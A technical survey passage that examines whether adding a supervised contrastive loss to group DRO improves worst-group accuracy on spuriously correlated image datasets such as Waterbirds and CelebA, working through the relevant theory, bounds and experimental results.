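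Kutsuna's queue holds 65,536 vectors, which changes the picture given by the four-image example. With balanced groups, about half of these vectors are negatives. Suppose that a positive has a cosine of 1 and that all 32,768 negatives have a cosine of −1, the most favourable case possible. In the one-positive form at $\tau=1$, the positive's share is still only

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+32{,}768\,e^{-1}}\approx0.0002.$$

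The coefficient on every positive is therefore within a small fraction of a per cent of its maximum, however far the positive is from the anchor. At these settings, the loss barely emphasises difficult positives beyond the effect of the sine in the gradient. The focus on the waterbird on land in the worked example requires a lower temperature or far fewer negatives.

### Where the group weights can enter

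In the joint objective as written, the weights $q_g$ multiply only the classification losses. If group DRO doubles the weight of blond men, the contrastive term does not change. Group membership can still affect that term through how the batch is sampled or through weights inside the contrastive loss.

Sampling affects both terms, because the same batch supplies the classification examples and the pairs. It also affects the queue. *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) points out that drawing from the queue is equivalent to drawing from the distribution that produced the batches. A queue filled from balanced batches is therefore balanced, while one filled from ordinary batches reproduces the training set's imbalance.

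Combining balanced sampling with loss weights can easily correct for group size twice. On Waterbirds, either method alone makes each image of a waterbird on land count about sixty times as much as an image of a landbird on land, so applying both to a plain average over the batch would make it count about 3,600 times as much. Group DRO avoids this because it averages the losses within each group before weighting them, so balanced sampling only makes those averages less noisy.

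*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) starts with contrastive training, followed by a classification stage that uses a balanced sampler throughout. The group weights stay equal for a number of initial epochs before the group DRO updates begin. The stated reason for the delay is that group DRO is very sensitive early in training to the random initialisation and to noisy examples from small groups.

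Weights inside the contrastive loss can apply to anchors, positives or negatives. Multiplying each $L_i$ by the weight of the anchor's group is the closest counterpart to ordinary reweighting. For positives, the weight has to multiply the logarithm. Audibert and colleagues note that a constant factor inside the logarithm would have no effect on training, because $\log(ax)$ and $\log(x)$ have the same derivative.

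Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, weight the positives in this way. They sort the positives of each anchor into three sets and divide a set's weight $\alpha_k$ equally among its $n_k$ members. With $\sigma_{ip}$ as before for the share of positive $p$ in the total, the loss is

$$L_i=-\sum_{p\in P(i)}w_{ip}\,\log\sigma_{ip},\qquad w_{ip}=\frac{\alpha_k}{n_k}\ \text{ for } p \text{ in set } k.$$

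On Waterbirds, images of the anchor's own species have $\alpha=4$ if they show the other background and $\alpha=2$ if they show the same one, while images of other species with the same label have $\alpha=1$. Each $\alpha$ is divided by the size of its set, which makes the weights per pair more unequal than the $\alpha$ values. If an anchor has two, five and fifty positives in the three sets, the weights per pair are 2, 0.4 and 0.02. On medical images, where patient identity takes the place of species, Nadir and colleagues also balance the groups in each batch and use inverse-frequency weights when fitting the final classifier, so they use group information in the contrastive loss, the batches and the classifier. The image encoder stays frozen and they fit the classifier separately, so the method does not optimise a joint objective.

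For negatives, *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) gives each pair its own temperature. Negatives that probably come from the anchor's domain, such as the same hospital, have a lower one. For a negative with a cosine of 0.6, lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.08 raises the exponent from 6 to 7.5 and makes the exponential about 4.5 times as large. The paper argues that a weight outside the exponential would have a negligible effect by comparison. This depends on the temperature, because

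$$w\,e^{s/\tau}=e^{(s+\tau\log w)/\tau}.$$

Doubling the weight of a negative is equivalent to adding 0.07 to its cosine similarity at $\tau=0.1$ and 0.69 at $\tau=1$, so a plain weight has a substantial effect at the higher temperature.

### How sampling changes the pairs

Suppose that a share $p$ of a class has one value of the spurious attribute and the rest has the other. Two examples drawn at random from the class then belong to different groups with probability $2p(1-p)$. For the 95/5 split of Waterbirds, this is

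$$2\times0.95\times0.05=0.095,$$

so about 9.5 per cent of same-label pairs are cross-group pairs. With balanced groups the figure is $2\times0.5\times0.5$, or 50 per cent.

Without balancing, the share of cross-group positives is only 5 per cent for a waterbird on water, but 95 per cent for a waterbird on land. Weighting the anchors so that both groups count equally would also bring the average share to 50 per cent, since $0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.95=0.5$, but each waterbird on water would still have very few cross-group positives.

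Balancing changes the negative pairs in the same way. If both classes have a 95/5 split in opposite directions, only 9.5 per cent of different-label pairs share a background. A network that embedded only the background would then make 90.5 per cent of the positive pairs similar and 90.5 per cent of the negative pairs dissimilar, so it could achieve a fairly low contrastive loss without using any features of the bird. Barbano and colleagues warn of this failure, in which clusters form around the spurious attribute despite an apparently low loss. Once the groups are balanced, the background correctly predicts whether two images share a label for only half of the positive pairs and half of the negative pairs, which is no better than chance.

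The effect of balancing depends on the dataset. In CelebA, where few of the blond people are men, balancing raises the cross-group share among blond pairs from 10.8 to 50 per cent. Non-blond people are already split almost evenly, with 66,874 men and 71,629 women, so their cross-group share hardly changes. The change is much larger in Zhang and colleagues' Colored MNIST, which has five colours and a 99.5 per cent correlation. If the exceptions are spread evenly over the other colours, balancing raises the cross-group share from about 1 to 80 per cent.

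These percentages are averages over many batches. A uniformly drawn batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains on average 1.5 waterbirds on land, and about 22 per cent of batches contain none. In those batches, no waterbird has a cross-group positive, and reweighting anchors or pairs cannot create one. A queue helps by keeping examples from earlier batches available.

With group-balanced sampling, the same batch contains about 32 waterbirds on land. There are only 56 photographs of them, so each appears on average four times in every seven batches. Pairing them with the roughly 1,060 photographs of waterbirds on water gives nearly 60,000 distinct cross-group pairs, but every pair includes one of those 56 photographs.

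## Why might pulling same-label representations together raise worst-group accuracy?

The final classification layer receives only the embedding, so two images with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same scores. If waterbirds on land have embeddings close to those of waterbirds on water, the network cannot do well on the second group and badly on the first. Zhang and colleagues formalised this argument by defining a distance between the groups of a class and proving a theorem about it. Newer methods, such as Nadir and colleagues', rely on the same reasoning.

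ERM leaves a large gap in accuracy between groups. Zhang and colleagues report that an ERM network correctly classified 95.0 per cent of waterbirds on water but only 62.6 per cent of waterbirds on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.3 per cent on land and 80.4 per cent on water. Weighting the two backgrounds by their training proportions of 95 to 5 gives an average accuracy on waterbirds of 93.4 per cent. This is 30.8 points above accuracy on the worse group, and the theorem limits this kind of gap.

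### The alignment loss

Let $z$ be the embedding of a training example before any scaling to unit length. For two groups $g$ and $g'$ with the same label, the *alignment loss* is the average distance between an embedding from one group and an embedding from the other:

$$L_{\mathrm{align}}(g,g')=\frac{1}{n_g\,n_{g'}}\sum_{x\in g}\sum_{x'\in g'}\|z-z'\|.$$

The alignment loss of a class, $L_{\mathrm{align}}(y)$, is the largest alignment loss between any two of its groups. Each Waterbirds class has only one pair of groups, because the dataset has two backgrounds.

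Zhang and colleagues compared alignment loss with worst-group accuracy on their five-colour version of Colored MNIST, which has five classes of two digits each. As the correlation grew stronger, the worst-group accuracy of ERM networks fell and their alignment loss rose. At a correlation of 99.5 per cent, ERM's worst-group accuracy was zero and its average accuracy was 20.1 per cent. A network that used only colour would score 20 per cent, since one test digit in five has its class's colour by chance.

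They also estimated how much information the embeddings contain about colour. A logistic regression predicts the colour $a$ from the embedding $z$, and the estimate compares its predictions with the overall frequencies of the colours:

$$\hat I(A;Z)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z}\sum_{a}p(a\mid z)\log\frac{p(a\mid z)}{p(a)}.$$

The result is zero if the embedding does not help to predict the colour, and it rose with the strength of the correlation. The same calculation with the label in place of the colour measures how much the embedding helps to predict the digit.

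Networks trained in different ways followed the same pattern. Correct-N-Contrast, the contrastive method of Zhang and colleagues, had the lowest alignment loss at every correlation strength. When the correlation exceeded 99 per cent, it also had higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice. The embeddings from Just Train Twice contained slightly more information about the digit than those from Correct-N-Contrast, but much more about the colour.

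These measurements do not establish that a lower alignment loss causes higher worst-group accuracy. A stronger correlation between colour and label makes colour a better predictor in training, which could separate the groups' representations and independently lower worst-group accuracy.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues gives a reason to expect a causal link. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

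$$L_{\mathrm{wg}}(y)-L_{\mathrm{avg}}(y)\ \le\ B\,C_1\,L_{\mathrm{align}}(y)+\max_{g\in G_y}C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(|G_y|/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $L_{\mathrm{wg}}(y)$ is the expected loss on new examples from the worst group with label $y$. $L_{\mathrm{avg}}(y)$ is the expected loss over the whole class, in which each group counts according to its frequency.
- $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of $W$, the weight matrix of the classification layer. Multiplying a vector by $W$ makes it at most $B$ times as long.
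- $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change. If the scores move by a distance $d$, the loss changes by at most $C_1d$. For cross-entropy, $C_1=\sqrt2$ is large enough.
- $C_2$ is the largest value that the loss can take.
- $G_y$ is the set of groups with label $y$, and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$.

The proof compares two groups of the same class and then extends the comparison to the class average.

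1. For a fixed network, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average loss on $n_g$ independent examples can lie from the expected loss of the group. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference is at most $C_2\sqrt{2\log(|G_y|/\delta)/n_g}$ for every group in the class.
2. The difference between the average training losses of $g$ and $g'$ equals the average of $\ell(Wz,y)-\ell(Wz',y)$ over all $n_gn_{g'}$ cross-group pairs, because every example of a group occurs in equally many pairs.
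3. For each pair, $|\ell(Wz,y)-\ell(Wz',y)|\le C_1\|W(z-z')\|\le BC_1\|z-z'\|$. Averaging over the pairs gives at most $BC_1L_{\mathrm{align}}(y)$.
4. The expected losses of the two groups therefore differ by at most this amount plus the two sampling errors from step 1. Twice the larger error covers both, which turns the 2 under the square root into an 8.
5. The class average is a weighted mean of the group losses. The worst group's loss exceeds it by a weighted mean of the differences from step 4, which cannot be more than the largest of them.

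Step 3 contains the intuition from the start of the section. It works only within a class, because both losses must refer to the same label $y$.

### How much the bound excludes

The sampling term does not depend on the embeddings, so alignment cannot reduce it. The table below gives its values for $\delta=0.05$. The Colored MNIST row assumes 48,000 training digits, of which 0.5 per cent break the correlation and are split evenly among the 20 rare groups.

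| Smallest group in the class | Examples | Groups in the class | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men, CelebA | 1,387 | 2 | $0.15\,C_2$ |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 2 | $0.73\,C_2$ |
| A rare colour, Colored MNIST | 12 | 5 | $1.75\,C_2$ |

A loss between 0 and $C_2$ cannot produce a gap larger than $C_2$. The bound therefore rules out no possible gap for Colored MNIST at this correlation strength, even though the measurements on that dataset are the main evidence for the link. With two groups per class, the bound also rules out nothing whenever the smaller group has fewer than 30 examples. On Waterbirds, the bound would allow a gap of 73 per cent of the maximum even with perfect alignment, whereas the ERM network's gap, measured in classification error, was about 31 per cent.

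Loose constants account for some of this. The usual form of Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each group with its own size, gives about $0.24\,C_2$ for waterbirds. But $C_2$ can be large. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so the theorem requires a cap on the loss or on the scores. If the cap is 6.9, which is the loss when the correct label receives a probability of 0.001, the Waterbirds term in the table is about 5.0.

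A small gap is also compatible with poor accuracy everywhere. A network that gives every image the same embedding has an alignment loss of zero and no gap within any class, but it cannot distinguish the classes. Zhang and colleagues address this with a corollary about the worst-group loss itself:

$$L_{\mathrm{wg}}\ \le\ \frac{L_{\mathrm{avg}}}{\min_y q_y}+B\,C_1\max_y L_{\mathrm{align}}(y)+\text{a sampling term},$$

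where $q_y$ is the share of all examples with label $y$. Waterbirds make up about 23 per cent of their dataset, so the average loss enters with a factor of 4.3. This is the better argument for a joint objective. The classification loss lowers the first term, and a contrastive loss may lower the second.

### The network has already seen the data

Step 1 of the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality and treats the network as fixed before the examples are drawn, but in practice the network is trained on those same examples. The inequality does not apply to a network that has memorised the sample. For 1,387 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, step 1 allows training and test error to differ by up to 0.07. In the CelebA networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained with standard regularisation, the difference for blond men was about 0.59.

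Measuring the alignment loss on held-out images would repair the step for judging a finished network, but explaining why training helps requires a bound that covers the trained network. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves such a bound. Up to constants, it limits the classification loss after contrastive training by the sum of three quantities: the contrastive loss, a generalisation term for having chosen the network from finite data, and the *internal discrepancy*, which is the expected distance between the mean embedding of an anchor's positives and the mean embedding of its class.

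If positives come at random from the whole class, both means are the same and the discrepancy is zero. If they come only from the class's other group, and a share $p$ of the class belongs to one group, the discrepancy is

$$\big(p^2+(1-p)^2\big)\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the mean embeddings of the groups. For a 95/5 split the factor is 0.905. With cross-group positives, then, a small contrastive loss is not enough for this guarantee, and the distance between the groups enters again. However, Wang and colleagues bound an average loss. A given average loss on Waterbirds is compatible with a loss up to 86 times as large on waterbirds on land, which make up one example in 86. Neither result alone guarantees good worst-group accuracy for a trained network.

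### Distances and angles

The theorem also concerns a different quantity from the one that SupCon with cosine similarity controls. If $r$ and $r'$ are the lengths of two embeddings and $\varphi$ is the angle between them, then

$$\|z-z'\|^2=(r-r')^2+2rr'(1-\cos\varphi).$$

The contrastive loss depends only on $\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between two embeddings. For example, two embeddings of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 are 4.47 apart. Doubling both lengths doubles their distance to 8.94 and also doubles the pair's contribution to the bound, but doesn't change the contrastive loss.

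Correct-N-Contrast does not normalise the embeddings it passes to the classifier. Doing so would fix this problem. An average cross-group cosine of 0.9 would then guarantee an alignment loss of at most $\sqrt{2-2\times0.9}\approx0.45$.

A lower alignment loss also does not by itself imply that one network has a smaller gap than another, because the bound depends only on the product of $B$ and the alignment loss. For example, halving every embedding and doubling $W$ halves the alignment loss but leaves all the scores unchanged.

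### Minimising the alignment loss directly

If only closeness within a class mattered, training on the alignment loss should work at least as well as training on a contrastive loss. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the contrastive loss in their method with the alignment loss, which is the average distance between anchors and positives, while keeping the classification loss and the selection of pairs. The table gives their printed results, with alignment loss and information in units of 0.1 and accuracies in per cent.

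| Dataset | Added loss | Alignment loss | Information about label | Information about spurious attribute | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Contrastive | 6.02 | 3.56 | 0.02 | 90.9 | 88.5 |
| Waterbirds | Alignment | 2.16 | 2.52 | 3.27 | 82.3 | 88.9 |
| CelebA | Contrastive | 3.00 | 2.44 | 1.45 | 89.9 | 88.8 |
| CelebA | Alignment | 2.59 | 2.00 | 1.59 | 82.3 | 85.9 |

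In both alignment rows, the printed average accuracy is lower than the worst-group accuracy, which is impossible because the average is a weighted mean of the group accuracies. The two figures in each row were most likely swapped. Zhang and colleagues write that the contrastive loss gave better results on both measures, which contradicts the printed figures for Waterbirds but agrees with the swapped ones. If so, the alignment loss lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.5 to 82.3 per cent on Waterbirds and from 88.8 to 82.3 per cent on CelebA.

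Cutting the alignment loss on Waterbirds by almost two thirds raised worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points at best, and probably lowered it by about six. The embeddings also contained more information about the background, even though they lay closer together. This is possible because a logistic regression can separate two clusters that are very near each other if each is tight enough.

Unlike SupCon, the alignment loss has no negatives. When the anchor is a waterbird on water and the negative is a landbird on water, the background is the same, so the network can push them apart only by using the bird or some other detail. The alignment loss applies no such pressure. It also lets the network reduce the loss by moving all embeddings closer together, and only the classification loss opposes that. In the four-image example of the previous section, SupCon would rule this solution out, because with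 all cosines equal to 1 the loss would be $\log4\approx1.39$, twice its minimum of 0.69. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the negatives, because the two losses also differ in how they measure similarity and how strongly they weight difficult positives.

The alignment loss is a poor guide to accuracy in another comparison too. Zhang and colleagues trained four versions of their method on Waterbirds that differed only in the choice of pairs. The alignment loss varied between 6.02 and 6.93, with standard deviations of up to 0.44, while worst-group accuracy varied between 62.3 and 88.5 per cent. A version with a loss of 6.67 reached 86.1 per cent, while one with a lower loss of 6.22 reached 82.2. By contrast, the amount of information about the background in the representations correctly predicted how all four versions ranked by worst-group accuracy.

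A likely reason is that the alignment loss combines the separation between groups with the variation within them. Suppose embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, as in a ResNet-50, and each coordinate varies independently within a group with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two groups with identical distributions then have an alignment loss of about $\sqrt{2\times2048\times0.1^2}=6.40$. Moving their means apart by one unit, ten times that standard deviation, raises the loss only to about 6.48. The loss reaches zero only if all embeddings in the class are identical, which is called class collapse.

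### Separation between the classes

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula that includes what the alignment argument leaves out. They assume that each group's embeddings are normally distributed, with the same covariance across groups, and that the rare groups are practically absent from training. The training data then consist almost entirely of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and the classifier places its boundary halfway between these two groups.

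Let $c$ be the distance between the two classes on the same background, and $s$ the distance between the two backgrounds within the same class. Both are measured along the direction that the classifier uses, in standard deviations of its score. A waterbird on water lies on average $(c+s)/2$ from the boundary, and a waterbird on land only $(c-s)/2$. If the classifier relies on the background at all, the worst-group error is therefore

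$$E_{\mathrm{wg}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-c}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $c=3$ and $s=1$ the error is 15.9 per cent. Reducing $s$ to 0.2 lowers it to 8.1 per cent. If the same training also reduces $c$ to 1, however, the error rises to 34.5 per cent, although the groups of each class are closer together than before.

The formula also shows why alignment is sufficient but not necessary. Step 3 of the earlier proof measures distance in every direction, whereas $s$ measures it only in the direction that affects the score. Embeddings can therefore differ greatly by background without causing errors if that difference doesn't affect the classifier's score.

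Park and colleagues turned the two distances into two penalties and added them to group DRO. The first discourages reliance on the spurious direction, and the second encourages separation between classes. On a version of Colored MNIST with a 95 per cent correlation, group DRO alone had a worst-group accuracy of 70.7 per cent. Adding either penalty alone raised it to 71.6 per cent, and the best combination reached 72.8 per cent. The gains are small, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.6 points, but their pattern fits the formula.

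The effect was much larger when Park and colleagues removed one group from training entirely, which is closer to the formula's assumptions. Group DRO then reached 44.1 per cent worst-group accuracy, and the combined method reached 59.6 per cent. Reweighting cannot increase the influence of a group with no examples, but a penalty on the embedding can still use the effect of colour in the remaining groups. The experiment used both penalties, so it does not show how much of the gain came from bringing groups together and how much from keeping classes apart.

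## How much does the plain cosine form add to group DRO?

The theory gives reasons to expect a benefit from SupCon but little indication of its size. Kutsuna ran the most direct test, adding SupCon to group DRO on CelebA. Averaged over four training settings, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.4 per cent without a regulariser to 71.1 per cent with the plain cosine form. Ordinary regularisers reached 81 to 85 per cent in the same settings. Kutsuna's main aim was to test a modified similarity, which did considerably better than the plain SupCon baseline.

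### The set-up

Kutsuna trained the ResNet-18 from random initial parameters for 50 epochs, using the balanced batches, the queue of 65,536 vectors, and the default temperature and coefficient of 1 described earlier. Weight decay was zero except in the runs that tested it. Each figure is the mean of five runs with different random seeds. Kutsuna measured test accuracy at the end of training rather than at the best checkpoint.

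The four settings combine two versions of group DRO with two learning-rate schedules. One version is Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm. The other is CVaR-DRO, which does use group labels here because Kutsuna applied it to the four groups defined by hair colour and gender. The learning rate either stayed at 0.001 or fell gradually during training.

The CelebA test set has about 20,000 portraits, of which only about 170 show blond men. When blond men are the worst group, each portrait accounts for 0.6 points of worst-group accuracy. All five runs use the same test portraits, so averaging over seeds does not remove the sampling error from this small group. Differences of two or three points are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

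### Results on hair colour

Kutsuna compared SupCon with weight decay, stochastic depth and RandAugment. Stochastic depth skips randomly chosen blocks of the network during training, and a higher rate makes it skip them more often. RandAugment alters the training images much more strongly than cropping and flipping do. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on the whole test set, averaged over the four settings.

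| Added to the DRO loss | Group DRO, fixed rate | CVaR-DRO, fixed rate | Group DRO, falling rate | CVaR-DRO, falling rate | Average | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4 | 67.6 | 50.2 | 73.3 | 61.4 | 94.8 |
| SupCon, cosine | 74.9 | 73.4 | 65.0 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 94.7 |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 | 78.9 | 79.6 | 65.4 | 85.6 | 77.4 | 92.9 |
| Weight decay, 0.001 | 79.7 | 75.5 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 81.2 | 89.8 |
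| Weight decay, 0.01 | 82.3 | 61.3 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 80.0 | 85.4 |
| Stochastic depth, 0.1 | 60.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 77.8 | 68.4 | 94.6 |
| Stochastic depth, 0.3 | 73.2 | 84.0 | 74.4 | 85.2 | 79.2 | 94.1 |
| Stochastic depth, 0.5 | 82.8 | 85.8 | 82.7 | 88.6 | 85.0 | 93.6 |
| RandAugment | 78.3 | 87.3 | 76.6 | 90.1 | 83.1 | 93.1 |

SupCon raised worst-group accuracy by about ten points on average across the four settings, but most of that gain came from the two that used ordinary group DRO. In those, accuracy rose by 20 points with a fixed learning rate and by 15 with a falling one, far more than the variation between seeds could explain. With CVaR-DRO, accuracy rose by 5.9 points in one setting and fell by 2.1 in the other. Each of these two changes is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so neither is clear evidence of an effect.

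Of the seven alternatives in the table, only the weakest stochastic depth had a lower average than SupCon. Even a weight decay of 0.0001, which Sagawa and colleagues treated as standard and too weak to make group DRO effective, gave an average six points higher than SupCon's. The value of 0.0001 may not be strictly equivalent in the two papers, because the training set-ups differ. Group DRO with no weight decay is an unusually weak starting point, which probably makes the gain from SupCon look larger than it would in normal use.

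The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SupCon. The table has three results each for weight decay and stochastic depth but only one for SupCon, and picking the best of three by test accuracy favours the first two methods. Even so, their middle results were 80.0 and 79.2 per cent, still well above SupCon's 71.1.

SupCon had the advantage of barely changing overall accuracy. Strong weight decay lowered it by up to nine points on average, mainly because it dropped to 68.6 per cent with CVaR-DRO at a fixed learning rate. However, stochastic depth at its best rate lowered overall accuracy by only about one point and improved worst-group accuracy far more than SupCon did.

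Kutsuna's results do not show whether SupCon adds anything on top of weight decay, because the SupCon runs had no weight decay. They compare SupCon with other regularisers as a substitute for them. A contrastive loss could in principle still help a network that weight decay has already stopped from memorising, since it penalises something different, but the size of any such benefit remains unmeasured.

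### A larger coefficient and other temperatures

Plain SupCon may have been too weak at the default settings. Kutsuna tested this for ordinary group DRO with a falling learning rate by changing one setting at a time.

| Contrastive loss | Coefficient | Temperature | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50.2 |
| SupCon, cosine | 1 | 1 | 65.0 |
| SupCon, cosine | 5 | 1 | 73.9 |
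| SupCon, cosine | 10 | 1 | 76.1 |
| SupCon, cosine | 1 | 0.1 | 43.6 |
| SupCon, cosine | 1 | 10 | 76.8 |

Larger coefficients improved accuracy, which was still rising slowly at the largest value tested. The best result with the plain cosine form matched RandAugment's 76.6 per cent in this setting but was well below stochastic depth (82.7 per cent) and weight decay (87.3 per cent).

The temperature results are more surprising, because the worst group did worse at a temperature of 0.1 than with no contrastive loss. The earlier four-image example suggested that a low temperature would help by concentrating the loss on the difficult pairs. The stronger gradient at low temperatures is unlikely to be the reason, since multiplying the coefficient by ten improved accuracy.

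Kutsuna gives no explanation, but the formula suggests one. At $\tau=10$, the largest possible exponential is only $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$ times the smallest, so every example in the queue counts almost equally. With many negatives, the loss for an anchor is then approximately

$$L_i^{\mathrm{one}}\approx\log|N(i)|+\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n\in N(i)}s_{in}-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}s_{ip}\Big).$$

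Minimising the plain cosine form pulls the anchor towards all positives and pushes it away from all negatives with nearly constant force. How well the network already separates the classes affects this force only through the sine in the gradient of the cosine.

At $\tau=0.1$, by contrast, the loss can run out in the same way as the classification loss. Suppose that training brings the positives to a cosine of 1 and 32,768 negatives to a cosine of −1. The loss is then

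$$\log\big(1+32{,}768\,e^{-20}\big)\approx0.00007,$$

and its derivative with respect to the positives' similarities is less than a thousandth of what it is at $\tau=1$. A contrastive loss that has almost vanished on the training set can no longer regularise the network, which was the reason for adding it. This would account for a low temperature giving no benefit, although it does not explain why accuracy fell below that of group DRO alone.

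Raising the temperature to 10 also makes the contrastive gradient about ten times smaller, yet accuracy improved. Raising the coefficient at the same time could compensate for the smaller gradient, but Kutsuna does not report that combination, or the effect of these changes in the other three settings. The plain cosine form might therefore be able to exceed 76.8 per cent.

### Where there was less to repair

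In a second CelebA experiment, Kutsuna trained networks to predict whether a person is smiling, with a slightly open mouth as the spurious attribute. This correlation is much less extreme. The smallest group makes up about 12 per cent of the images, whereas blond men make up less than one per cent. Worst-group accuracy again declined during training with group DRO alone, but more slowly.

The gains from SupCon were correspondingly smaller. With ordinary group DRO, it raised worst-group accuracy from 79.7 to 84.4 per cent at a fixed learning rate and from 79.3 to 84.1 at a falling one. With CVaR-DRO, it lowered accuracy from 88.0 to 86.1 at the fixed rate and raised it from 86.2 to 86.5 at the falling one. Average accuracy across the four settings rose from 83.3 to 85.3 per cent, compared with 87.3 for the best stochastic depth.

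On this task, SupCon was at least safer than some of the alternatives. RandAugment averaged 68.6 per cent, because it did very badly with CVaR-DRO, and the strongest weight decay averaged 64.2 per cent. Across the eight settings of the two CelebA tasks, SupCon never lowered average worst-group accuracy by more than 2.1 points.

Two further experiments added SupCon to ordinary cross-entropy without group weights, so they show the effect of the contrastive loss alone. The test data came from places absent from training. Half of the Camelyon17 patches contain tumour, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. iWildCam has photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at 323 locations, labelled with 182 classes, including one for no animal. Accuracies in per cent were as follows.

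| Dataset | Source of test images | Cross-entropy | With cosine SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Training hospitals | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Camelyon17 | First new hospital | 55.0 | 72.4 |
| Camelyon17 | Second new hospital | 52.9 | 56.9 |
| iWildCam | Training locations | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| iWildCam | First set of new locations | 29.9 | 30.8 |
| iWildCam | Second set of new locations | 47.3 | 47.4 |

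The gain of 17 points at the first new hospital is large and similar to RandAugment's, though the strongest weight decay reached 80.0 per cent. The gain at the second hospital is smaller than its standard error, and all seven settings of the other regularisers did better there, with accuracies from 58.9 to 68.1 per cent. On iWildCam, nothing changed by more than a point.

Kutsuna also plotted the Camelyon17 embeddings of the training patches. As intended, SupCon brought patches with the same label from different hospitals closer together, except for tumour patches from one hospital. Aligning the three training hospitals in this way was evidently not enough for the network to generalise to the second new hospital, where it remained only slightly better than guessing.

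SupCon generally helped more when accuracy on the neglected data fell further during training. It helped most for hair colour and at the first new hospital, where the fall was large. It helped less on the smiling task, where the fall was gentler, and made almost no difference on iWildCam, where Kutsuna saw no fall. Kutsuna suggests that the many camera locations in the iWildCam training data may already have prevented this kind of overfitting.

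However, SupCon does not always help when accuracy declines during training. Accuracy also fell at the second new hospital, and on hair colour with CVaR-DRO, but SupCon brought no clear gain in either case. The pattern also partly reflects how Kutsuna measured accuracy, because a method that slows a decline shows the largest benefit when accuracy is measured after the decline.

### What early stopping would change

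The simplest way to avoid the decline is to keep the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Group DRO already requires group labels for all the training data, so labelling a validation set usually takes little extra work. Kutsuna plots accuracy throughout training but does not compare the best checkpoints with and without SupCon. That comparison would show whether SupCon leads to a better network or only preserves a good one for longer.

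In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) used group DRO as a baseline for their method, which removes the training examples that most harm the worst group. On CelebA hair colour, they too trained a ResNet-18 from random initial parameters, with a weight decay of 0.0001 and early stopping on worst-group validation accuracy, and group DRO reached 90.6 per cent.

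That is higher than any result in the hair-colour table. Kutsuna's runs of ordinary group DRO with the same nominal weight decay ended at 78.9 and 65.4 per cent. The two studies may differ in other training details, so early stopping may not account for the whole difference. Still, plain SupCon is unlikely to add ten points to a baseline of 90.6, so the gain from 61.4 to 71.1 is not a reliable estimate of what it adds to well-tuned group DRO.

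Early stopping needs a validation set with enough examples of the worst group to identify the right checkpoint, and the best stopping point for one group may be too early for another. A regulariser that kept accuracy stable would make the choice of checkpoint matter less. In Kutsuna's curves, plain SupCon slowed the decline only slightly with ordinary group DRO and had little effect with CVaR-DRO, so the evidence for even this more modest benefit is weak.

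### Pretrained networks

No published test appears to measure what plain SupCon adds to group DRO on a pretrained vision or language model. This is a serious gap because most people now start from a pretrained network. Group DRO can still fail on such networks, as Sagawa and colleagues found on CelebA, but early stopping was enough to fix that failure, which leaves much less room for SupCon to improve the results.

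Two later methods draw on both contrastive learning and distributionally robust optimisation, but neither isolates the effect of adding plain SupCon to group DRO. *Learning from Heterogeneity* (2025) uses SupCon in a method for recognising facial expressions in video. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* follows a contrastive stage with a group DRO stage, where it uses different learning rates for different layers to avoid destroying the representations already learned.

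In an earlier experiment, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022, *Spread Spurious Attribute*) compared the two losses as alternatives. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with group DRO and, separately, with the contrastive method of Zhang and colleagues, using the true group labels to choose the pairs. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.5 per cent with group DRO and 87.4 with the contrastive method. On Waterbirds, the figures were 89.2 and 90.0. Neither loss was better on both datasets, and the differences were around one point. Combining the losses might beat either alone, depending on how much their benefits overlap, which this comparison does not measure.

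The evidence for combining group DRO with other penalties on the embedding is slightly better. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023) classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with a pretrained ResNet-50. In their training data, bandages were common in benign images and rare in malignant ones. They added an adversarial loss, which trains the embedding so that a second classifier cannot predict from it whether the image contains a bandage.

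Group DRO alone left the embeddings almost as clustered by group as ERM did. The adversarial loss without group DRO failed to remove the information about bandages from the benign images, perhaps because the main classifier was still using it. Combining the two reduced the clustering substantially. This suggests that reweighting and a penalty on the embedding can complement each other, which is the premise of the joint objective.

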